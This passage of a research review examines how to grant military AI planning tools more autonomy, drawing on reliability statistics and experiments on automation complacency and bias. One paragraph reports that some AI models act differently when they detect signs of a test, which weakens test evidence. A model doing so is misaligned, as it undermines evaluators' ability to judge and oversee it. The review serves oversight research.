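The runs may also not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists explanations other than reliability for a string of successes: the inputs may happen to be easy, or the method of creating tests may never produce the cases in which the system fails. Thirty plans for crossing the same river in good weather could provide little more evidence than one.

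A good overall record can also hide poor performance on one task. In *The Checking Problem*, one AI model was right 92.7% of the time across all the office tasks in a test, but only 31.9% of the time on reconciling accounts. That supports keeping a separate record for each function, as the brigade does. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when logs don't say whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, analysts can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious.

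### From exercises to war

The 3/*n* bound holds only for conditions like those in which the staff built the record. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in a review of AI for military decisions that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Combat data are scarce, and nobody has accurate models of how an enemy will behave.

A tool may fail more often in combat than in exercises because an enemy looks for the cases in which it fails. An enemy who learns how the software picks targets can feed it false signals and make those failures common. Breaking Defense noted in 2019 that unreliable or falsified data reduce the trust a commander can place in AI, while a faster fight forces the commander to rely on it more. Commanders are therefore likely to face the most pressure to stop checking the tool's output when its exercise record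 is least useful for judging its reliability.

Software updates reduce the number of past tests that count as evidence for the current version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software, and that results from earlier versions of machine-learning components are unlikely to help. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats thorough retraining of a component, or a move to another country, as changing the failure rate. If developers retrain a planning tool every month and the brigade tests one draft a day, each version gets about 30 runs. Without evidence that carries over between versions, the upper bound on the failure rate never falls below about 10%.

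Some models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Some state in their output that the situation might be a test, and good behaviour in those cases is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. A military exercise with an invented country and a scripted enemy could easily trigger the same response.

Staff performance also changes with conditions. Staff who catch 80% of errors in a quiet classroom may catch far fewer on the third night of an operation. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that the Army cannot assume civilian findings about reliance on AI will hold under fatigue, danger and broken communications. He wants experiments at the Army's combat training centres that vary these conditions, for example by comparing rested units with sleep-deprived ones.

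Exercises are still useful, especially for finding reasons to reject a tool, because one that misreads maps in training will probably misread them in war. A tool may still fail later even if it reads maps well in training.

### Confidence or measured reliability

An alternative to scaling speed with trust is to set autonomy by measured reliability and the harm a failure would cause, regardless of how the leader feels. Rabanser and colleagues argue for this approach. In their example, an agent gets nine tasks in ten right, but nobody can predict which one it will get wrong. It may still be helpful when a person reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable if it acted alone. An organisation could require minimum reliability scores before moving an agent from a trial to real use.

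Besides accuracy, their scores cover whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, handles reworded instructions and predicts when it is likely to be wrong. The severity of its failures is scored separately. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly. A leader who judges a new tool by its most impressive answers could therefore give it too much freedom.

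Other proposals specify how an agent moves between levels. *Soei* (2026), on AI agents that write software, requires stronger evidence at each higher level. An agent that hands back edits without step-by-step approval must verify or flag every claim it makes about its work. One that releases software unattended must also leave a record that others can replay. An agent automatically loses its level if its results worsen, for example after a model upgrade. Weber and Taneja require both good results and a recorded human decision for promotion, but make demotion automatic. Such thresholds already exist outside the armed forces. A Utah pilot, reported by Becker's Hospital Review in October 2026, relaxes doctors' review of an AI's prescriptions after set numbers of patients.

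For military tools, CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context staff may use them, and that units regularly renew their certification. These proposals are sensible, but none includes a trial comparing a reliability-based rule with a leader's own judgement. Weber and Taneja's demonstration used 40 to 60 prompts for each set-up and had one AI model grade another's answers. It did not test whether their rule triggers promotion at the right time.

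A reliability rule also works only where reliability can be measured. Pfaff thinks reliability is a good basis for trust when software identifies vehicles, because someone can in principle check the answer. It works less well for plans and predictions, because a plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite resting on a false pattern in the data. The brigade can score its tool's road timings but will struggle to score its estimates of what the enemy intends. For such work, Pfaff would have commanders repeatedly assess how well the whole team of people and machines understands its surroundings and adapts to them, which leaves much more to judgement than a threshold does.

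Defenders of confidence reply that leaders will not use a machine they do not trust, however well it performs. RUSI's *Trust in AI*, from a British defence think tank, assumes that effective adoption depends on trust at every level, from operators to the public. Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports that policymakers, academics and military leaders agree that service members' trust is essential to teaming with machines, though what shapes that trust is unclear.

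The reply is correct, but it only gives leaders a reason to build trust. It doesn't justify checking less once they have it. Some distrust is also well founded. Breaking Defense reported in 2019 that the head of the U.S. Air Force's Air Combat Command did not trust Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI for analysing images, and that the project's former director admitted early versions were right only a little more than half the time. Confidence can also rise without good cause. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the display that helped people find errors faster also made them more confident, but no more accurate.

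Official advice has tended to tie confidence to reliability. A National Academies report quotes a U.S. commission on AI that wanted the government to establish "justified confidence" through robust, reliable systems and better testing.

The two rules can work together if measured reliability and the consequences of failure set the highest level of autonomy a tool may have, and the leader chooses a level at or below it. Doubt alone would then be enough for the leader to lower the level at once, since the leader may know that the enemy has started jamming before any score reflects it. Raising it would take more than confidence. Lijo's figures support this asymmetry, because a tenfold error toward too much trust does several times as much harm as a tenfold error toward too little.

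### Whether people can afford to check at machine speed

According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, human review guarantees defeat in some fights. Its main example is cyber defence. The piece cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If an enemy's AI can attack within minutes, a repair that needs a person's approval may come too late.

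The article also argues that when approval has become a formality, it delays the team and adds little protection. The author would not allow autonomy everywhere, and would distinguish reversible actions, such as patching an isolated computer, from lethal strikes. Trust should come from realistic testing, which the article says most of these systems still lack.

Some decisions must be made too quickly to be checked, but most of a brigade's planning takes hours, and the 23-hour orders left time for review. Pfaff argues that advantage comes from adapting faster than the enemy, not simply from deciding faster, and a quick decision based on a false picture makes it harder to adapt. Annett and Giordano add that a fast tempo tempts units to stop testing whether a tool still works, so commanders may act on the model's output instead of what is happening on the ground.

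Yet careful checking may become more expensive as machines improve. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon which found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. An army cannot solve this by telling officers to pay attention, because even motivated supervisors can review only so much, as the paper also notes.

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Annett and Giordano think approving only the final strike is too late, because software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, while approving every step is too slow. They would build the commander's intent and limits into the software beforehand, so that people constrain each automated choice without pausing it. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2* similarly proposes that people supervise the decision cycle instead of acting within it.

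This has the advantage of moving the checking to an earlier, calmer moment. The brigade applies the idea in a limited way by listing the convoy changes its tool may make alone. But someone still has to test whether the software applies the limits as the commander meant them, and no commander can foresee every situation. Annett and Giordano outline mathematically how their system would weigh a commander's guidance, but they do not report a trial of it.

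When an action is reversible and delay would do harm, a team can let the machine act and check a sample afterwards. When an action is irreversible and there is time, the argument in The Cipher Brief and the case for checking both give reason for a careful human decision. The dispute is mainly about irreversible actions that leave no time for one, such as firing at an aircraft that could be hostile or an airliner. More confidence in the machine does not settle those cases, because a wrong shot would do so much harm that only a very long and relevant record could justify leaving out the check.

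## Laboratory experiments on how more automation affects attention and error

The simple model of checking does not show whether people check less carefully as a machine takes on more work. Psychologists have studied this question in laboratories for more than thirty years. In most of their experiments, the machine's level of autonomy stays the same throughout a session, and the machine fails at some point.

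### A simulated cockpit

Many of these experiments use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA computer program that imitates the workload of a cockpit but requires no knowledge of flying. On one screen, the participant steers a drifting marker back to a target with a joystick, switches pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and watches gauges for out-of-range readings, all at the same time. The full battery also includes radio messages. An experimenter can let the computer do one of the tasks and see whether the participant notices when the automation fails.

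In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people completed four half-hour sessions in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The software missed some, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

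After about 20 minutes, people using software with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using software whose reliability varied. Some of the constant software was consistently poor, so people may stop watching for failures because the software's reliability never changes, and not only because it has a good record.

People caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, regardless of how reliable the software was, but they did so badly when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

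Both groups had the same manual work, and one caught many more failures, so the other could probably have caught more too. Missed failures alone do not prove complacency, because someone may sensibly neglect the gauges to keep the fuel tanks from running dry.

When instructors plant errors to decide whether a staff may move up a stage, the test should therefore include the staff's other work, such as answering radios and briefing a commander.

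### Why attention goes elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain such results by how people divide their attention. People with several tasks give most of their attention to the ones that will go wrong if neglected, and withdraw it from the one the machine is doing. Usually nothing bad happens, so looking away seems right. In their account, complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

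Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. Automation bias also affected teams, so a second officer may not catch what the first one missed. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and they concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion may be too pessimistic about some kinds of training, such as letting people see the machine fail before they rely on it.

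Reports from real flights fit the attention account. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which failure to monitor was the main problem. The most frequent reason was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. If the same is true of a brigade staff, reducing the supervising officer's other work could help more than warning the officer not to trust the tool.

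People also differ in how they respond to automation. In one experiment that Gawron describes, 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation before working on tasks like those in the cockpit simulation. Students whose answers suggested a tendency to complacency were worse at both monitoring the automated system and steering. Another set of experiments, in which people could choose whether to use an automated aid, showed that most people can underuse an aid that some overuse. Only 35% of students used the aid under normal conditions and 50% when they were busy, but use did not fall after the aid failed. In a follow-up, one-third of the pilots kept using it for as long as it was failing.

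### What happens as automation increases

The 1993 experiment varied how reliable the software was, but not how much of the task it did. The main evidence on the effects of automating more is a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 18 experiments. Its main finding was that more automation improves results while the machine works and worsens them when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

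Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. The work had four stages, from gathering information to carrying out an action, and a machine counted as more automated if it did more within a stage or also took on a later one.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result. They counted two results as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite and around 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the average tau across experiments.

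| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | Better performance |
| Main task by hand, after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Worse performance |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | Better performance, though five experiments found no effect |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 | Lower workload, just short of statistical significance |
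| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower awareness, though four experiments found no effect and two found the opposite |

Tau measures how consistently results rise or fall as automation increases, not how much they change, so a commander cannot use these figures to work out how many extra errors a more autonomous tool would cause. The figures do show that the benefit in normal use appeared more consistently than any of the drawbacks.

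The losses were most consistent when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments compared automation that analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. Tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The analysts' explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to keep track of the situation, which prepares them to take over. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 reflects strong agreement between two experiments and is much weaker evidence than it appears.

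In the meta-analysis, every increase in automation seemed to carry some extra risk, so the results do not support a simple rule that medium automation is best. The analysts would keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where taking over by hand matters a great deal. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo gave similar advice for battlefield systems in 2007, based on less data.

In this analysis, a breakdown means that the automation stops completely and a person has to do the task by hand, as would happen if a brigade's network went down in the middle of planning. A draft that sends tanks over a closed bridge is a different kind of failure, because the staff get no signal that anything is wrong. The analysts counted following wrong advice, and missing problems that the machine had not flagged, as signs of poor situation awareness. The situation awareness row of the table is therefore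 the closest to the brigade's bad drafts, and its results are among the most mixed.

### Whether professionals show the same losses

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. One of the other four used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, so only three tested experts. Experience made no clear difference to the results, but three experiments are too few to be sure.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested professional crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Software helped the crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and the experiment compared manual work with three degrees of automation. Crews with more automation handled faults no worse and did better on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack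 model is of little use to designers of complex systems. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they had already questioned why design advice depends on a model that may not predict much.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the software in this experiment never failed. The fault was a plant valve that did not close, and software that helps people manage faults should make them manage faults better. They also object to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a loss. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

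The objection about the valve is persuasive, but the experiment is still relevant. For staff, the tool usually works and the trouble comes from the situation, as when shelling blocks a road and the software finds another. More automation may well help professionals deal with surprises like that, but leave them less ready when the tool itself does something unexpected. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis had few real operators and leave open how far it applies to complex work.

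### From the walk stage to the run stage

The meta-analysis suggests that the greatest loss of attention may come before the run stage, when the tool first acts alone. At the walk stage, the brigade's staff review the tool's draft instead of writing most of the plan themselves, so the tool is already choosing actions. Officers are still in the loop, but reviewing those choices does not replace the practice they used to get from making them.

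The move from walk to run mainly automates the last stage, carrying out the action. The meta-analysis did not measure that step separately. Automating the action may add little to the loss that has already happened, but it removes the pause in which someone could notice a bad plan.

Before a commander lets the tool act alone, it is worth checking how the walk stage has affected the staff. When instructors take the tool away without warning, they could compare the finished plan with those the same officers wrote in the crawl stage. If their planning is much worse, the officers are not ready to take over from a tool that acts in seconds.

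The brigade could also have the tool work out timings and fuel for several routes and leave the staff to pick one. This would save less time than a complete draft, and the tool would still influence which routes they considered. Leaving the choice to officers makes most sense for decisions such as committing the reserve, where a staff that had lost track of the battle could not recover quickly.

### Wrong advice from AI systems

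The machines in the older experiments followed scripts and failed when the experimenter chose. A language model can fail in unplanned ways, and it can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In recent experiments, the share of people who accept wrong advice ranges from less than 10% to about 90%, depending on who they are and what they can check.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an adviser. In the third of their four experiments, with 420 participants, a language model advised some of the students. It argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the student felt about 95% sure of. The table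 shows how many students gave up that answer.

| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no statistically significant difference. Students followed an adviser that had been wrong every time about as readily as one that had been right every time. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, students were unsure of the fifth question, and about 90% accepted the adviser's answer regardless of the adviser's record.

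Feedback protected students from the bad adviser, but it also seems to have made a mistake by the good adviser more dangerous. Two-thirds of the students who had seen the good adviser get four answers right then accepted its wrong answer to a fifth question, even though they knew the correct one. Four correct answers are very little evidence of reliability, because by the method used earlier for clean records, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

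Graduated autonomy usually assumes that people start out wary and learn to trust a machine through experience. In these experiments, reliance tended to be high from the first question and to fall when people saw errors. If officers respond similarly, the crawl stage may need to lower their trust before raising it. In the fourth experiment, students also followed the language model more often than a human adviser (83% versus 65%).

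These results probably overstate the danger of an ordinary planning tool, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts. The students also had nothing at stake beyond course credit.

Automation can mislead professionals in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

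Other experts have been much harder to mislead. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) analysed 560 assessments in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 cases (about 7%) and corrected a mistake of their own in only 29. Time pressure did not make them accept wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger, which matters for a commander who wants faster decisions. However, the comparison rests on few cases.

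*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the test closest to military use. In it, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Each cadet made a choice, usually received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries.

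In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the gap. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing, but the gap remained when the researchers allowed for this. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people first used AI chatbots between the two surveys.

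The cadets switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing. The researchers treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description was unrelated to the advice's accuracy. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had read, but this doesn't show that they could detect when an adviser is reliable.

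The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure includes people who had already given the right answer and so had no reason to switch. That makes it hard to tell whether distrust is a much bigger problem than automation bias, as the figure would suggest.

There is better evidence that people fail to use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A staff could likewise fail to benefit from a tool that plans better than they do.

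### What reduces the acceptance of wrong advice

Much of the difference between these results may come from what people know and how much they care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that in many experiments with strong automation bias, paid online workers did unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs, though the radiologists are a clear exception. The pattern still favours requiring officers to learn to plan by hand first, and it fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people who were surer of their first answer were harder to mislead.

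A common remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and the brigade's crawl stage uses the same method. The pathology experts and the cadets also decided first, and few of them accepted wrong advice. The students who used a language model decided first too, but they then followed the model about 90% of the time on questions they were unsure of. Deciding first seems to help mainly when people have good grounds for their decision.

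Explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. In the experiment with 420 students, participants agreed with the wrong answer 42% of the time when the adviser argued for it, compared with 17% when the adviser gave only the answer in a one-line message. A planning tool that writes a paragraph defending its route may therefore be more dangerous than one that lists the bridges and their weight limits, which an engineer can look up.

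The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Feedback on individual decisions is one way to do that, and it is how the students recognised a bad adviser. An instructor who has planted the errors can give this feedback within minutes, but in an operation, a staff may not learn for days whether a plan was sound, and may never learn whether the one they rejected would have worked better.

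## Laboratory experiments on automation that changes level during a task

Most of the experiments described so far kept the machine's share of the work fixed, but others changed it partway through the task. Their results suggest that changing the level can lower workload and restore attention, but there is little good evidence that it works better than a well-chosen fixed level. Most of these systems responded to people's workload or performance, not to their trust in the machine.

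Researchers compare automation that changes level during a task with manual work or with static automation. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a U.S. Army literature review by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), defines static automation as a division of work that does not change with conditions, as with an ordinary autopilot. The comparison with static automation matters more, because any aid that does some of the work may improve on manual work, regardless of when it comes on.

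### Handing a task back to the person

People who monitor software for a long time often stop noticing its failures. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a short period of manual work would restore attention. Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions on tasks much like those in the 1993 cockpit experiment, with software monitoring the engine gauges.

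Midway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes and then gave them back to the software. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly did this. Both arrangements improved monitoring.

A brigade could copy the fixed schedule without sensors or anyone having to judge who had stopped paying attention. For example, the staff could plot every route by hand on the second day of each exercise. The experiment lasted only 90 minutes, so it does not show how often they would need to do this over months of use. It also tested attention rather than skill. Ten minutes of manual work might remind an officer to check the bridges, but it would not restore planning skills that had faded.

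Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, studied both how much of a control task the machine did and when it did it. According to Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, a statistical review of this research, the level of automation mainly determined how much work the team got through, while switching between manual and automated periods helped people with a second task, watching for events. Johnson suggests that the automated periods freed people to catch events they would otherwise have missed. Level and timing therefore seem to affect different things, and a commander who has given a tool the wrong work cannot fix that by changing when the tool does it.

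### Giving the machine more when people fall behind

An adaptive system can also move work from the person to the machine. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports an Army-funded experiment in which 16 young adults supervised a simulated drone and ground robot. Each person ran twelve five-minute missions, identifying targets in the drone's pictures, rerouting the robot around obstacles, answering radio calls and pressing a key whenever a unit moved on the map.

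Such movements are easy to miss. In an earlier trial without automation, people noticed 35% of them while working on the drone's pictures, and only 13% when the robot's status bar was flashing.

In a third of the missions, people did everything themselves. In another third, software took over target identification halfway through. In the rest, the software took over at that point only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

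After the halfway point, people noticed 23% of the changes when working manually, 43% with static automation and 58% with adaptive automation. They rated their workload at 42.5 out of 100 when working manually, 32.5 with static automation and 23.8 with adaptive automation. They correctly answered 30% of questions about the situation when working manually, 58% with static automation and 66% with adaptive automation, but the difference between static and adaptive automation on these questions was not statistically significant.

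People received almost the same help in the adaptive and static conditions, although Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the advantage of adaptive automation to help that arrives only when a person needs it. The adaptive system switched the software on in 60 of its 64 missions, including every mission with high workload. It did so at the same moment as the static system and left the software on until the end. Excluding the people who had gone without the software did not change the results.

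Matching help to need therefore cannot explain much of the gap between 43% and 58%, and with only 16 participants, some of that gap may be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that busy people benefit when software takes over a task. It does not show what happens when the software mislabels a target, because the researchers report no such errors.

When people did badly, the 1996 system gave them more work and the 2009 system gave them less. Both responses may be right, because people can miss things when they have stopped paying attention or when they have too much to do. A rule that responds to poor performance has to distinguish between these causes. When the brigade's engineer approves a route over a flooded bridge, route planning goes back to the crawl stage. That is the right remedy if the engineer had stopped checking routes, but an engineer who was also answering two radios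 may need fewer jobs instead.

### When the person has to ask for help

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* reports two NASA-funded experiments in which Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues measured the disadvantage of having a busy person set the machine's level of automation. In each experiment, they analysed 36 students who used a cockpit simulation for three 15-minute trials, during which steering switched between manual and automatic. The students also managed fuel, watched for failures in monitoring software and tried to remember the readings on other displays.

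In the first experiment, software estimated each student's engagement from the ratio of fast brain waves to slower ones. For half of the students, it used this estimate to switch the steering. Each of the others received the same schedule of switches as a student in that group, regardless of their own brain waves.

In the second experiment, half of the students could press the space bar to automate the steering for ten seconds, as often as they liked. Each student in the other half received the schedule that a student in the first half had chosen, and could not change it.

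| | Own brain waves set the schedule | Same schedule, own brain waves ignored | Student chose the schedule | Same schedule, no choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel error (lower is better) | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Software failures caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Display readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |

Only two of the differences in the table between groups in the same experiment were statistically significant. Students who chose their own schedule had 43% more fuel error and reported a higher workload than students who received the same schedule without a choice.

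Both groups had the same amount of automated steering, and it should have been better timed for the students with the space bar, who could ask for it when they needed it. Bailey and colleagues conclude that these students had the extra task of watching their own performance and deciding when to ask, which took attention away from the fuel. Most of them automated the steering only about 7% of the time, so they got little help in return for this work. The ten-second limit may have added to the work, because they soon had to decide again.

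Students who pressed the key more often also steered worse and reported more workload. The researchers treat this as further evidence of the burden, but students who were already struggling may have asked for help more often.

Students whose brain waves set the schedule reported about 20% less workload than students who chose it themselves, but the two groups took part in separate experiments and did not differ significantly on any of the tasks. The brain-wave system had no significant overall benefit compared with its own control group. It did seem to help students whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency. These students remembered the displays about as well as other students when their own brain waves set the schedule, but worse when someone else's did.

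These results count against asking a busy leader to adjust a tool's freedom in the middle of a task. A commander who must decide, each time shelling blocks a road, whether the tool may reroute convoys is in the same position as the students with the space bar. Deciding between exercises lets the commander make the choice once, with time to think, which is another reason for the brigade to settle its triggers in advance.

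Johnson describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they could set the level of automation themselves than when the system set it. Systems that intervened after performance dropped sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. An officer could easily take such an intervention as criticism of her work.

### Army aviators and suggested handoffs

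A system can also suggest a change and let the person decide, so the person doesn't have to notice that a change is needed. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions on the laboratory's version of the cockpit simulation, in which they watched warning lights, answered radio calls, steered and managed fuel. Software could take over any of these tasks and score about 80% on it, similar to a beginner or slightly better.

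The software estimated workload from a model of how the tasks interfere with each other. It picked a task to take over when the estimate rose above an upper limit, and a task to give back when the estimate fell below a lower limit. With voluntary handoff, the software suggested the change with a coloured switch and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoff, the software made the change and the aviator could not refuse or reverse it.

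In two of the four sessions, a transparent display showed the workload estimate and the limits, and let the aviator adjust some of the software's settings. In the other two, the display was opaque, so the aviator saw only the switches. Each aviator worked with all four combinations. The table gives average scores, and higher numbers in the first four rows mean better performance.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
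|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio task, out of 100 | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Efficiency at combining tasks | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding the situation, out of 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next, out of 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while software ran it | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

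Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload, although they had expected it to reduce workload. In their combined analysis of ten measures, the display had a clear effect (p = 0.002), while the type of handoff did not. But the aviators did not report more workload with the transparent display, and their heart and pupil measurements did not differ significantly either.

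The effect came mainly from how efficiently aviators combined tasks and how well they watched the warning lights. The researchers write that both measures were worse with the transparent display, but this contradicts their table of averages, which shows that both were better.

The situation awareness results have the same problem. The researchers paused the simulation and asked aviators what was happening and what would happen next. They conclude that the opaque display improved both understanding and prediction. The averages support this for understanding, but the average prediction score was much higher with the transparent display, 0.63 against 0.29.

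Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations available on request. That advice has little support until someone resolves the contradiction. If the averages are correct, showing aviators how the system made its decisions helped them combine tasks and predict events, but somewhat reduced their understanding of the current situation.

The case for voluntary handoff is better. Aviators averaged 69 on the radio task with voluntary handoff and 44 with forced handoff. On questions about understanding, they averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoff and 0.64 with forced handoff. However, one of those questions asked which tasks the software had recently taken over, which is easier to remember after approving each change. On questions about what the displays currently showed, aviators did slightly better with forced handoff.

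Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoff improved trust (p = 0.002), while the type of display made no significant difference. They base this mostly on eye movements. With voluntary handoff, aviators spent about half as much time looking at the fuel task while the software was running it. Their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly.

The researchers interpret this as better calibrated trust, but aviators who looked away may have been complacent, because software that scores about 80% needs watching.

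The experiment had no manual or static condition, so it can compare types of adaptive automation but cannot show whether adapting helped. Its forced handoff was also unusually strict, since a person on the loop could normally reverse the change. Voluntary handoff did not significantly increase workload, unlike the space bar in Bailey and colleagues' experiment. A prompt may remove much of the added workload of choosing. The brigade's tool could offer to take over convoy timings when radio traffic gets heavy, and wait for an officer to agree.

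### What each step up in autonomy gains

A leader who raises a tool's autonomy one step at a time also needs to know how much each step helps. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four levels of autonomy in simulated reconnaissance with four drones. Every participant worked at all four levels, in different orders. The level stayed fixed within each five-minute mission, so the study did not test adaptive automation.

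The drones flew themselves and photographed possible targets. Either the participant or the drones then labelled each target as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end, the participant chose a route free of enemies for a supply convoy. The drones missed two targets in each mission and, when they did the labelling, mislabelled two of the 24 they found. The analysis covered 41 people, more than half of whom had never used a drone.

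| Level | What the drones did with a target | Targets correct | Reported workload | People who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Left the labelling to the person | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | Suggested a label | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | Filled in a label and waited for approval | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | Labelled and filed it, and the person could correct it | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

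The useful step was from advice to consent, which significantly improved accuracy and reduced stress and workload. The drones were equally reliable at both levels. The difference was that consent let the participant approve a label with one action instead of selecting it, a small saving that can matter when targets arrive quickly.

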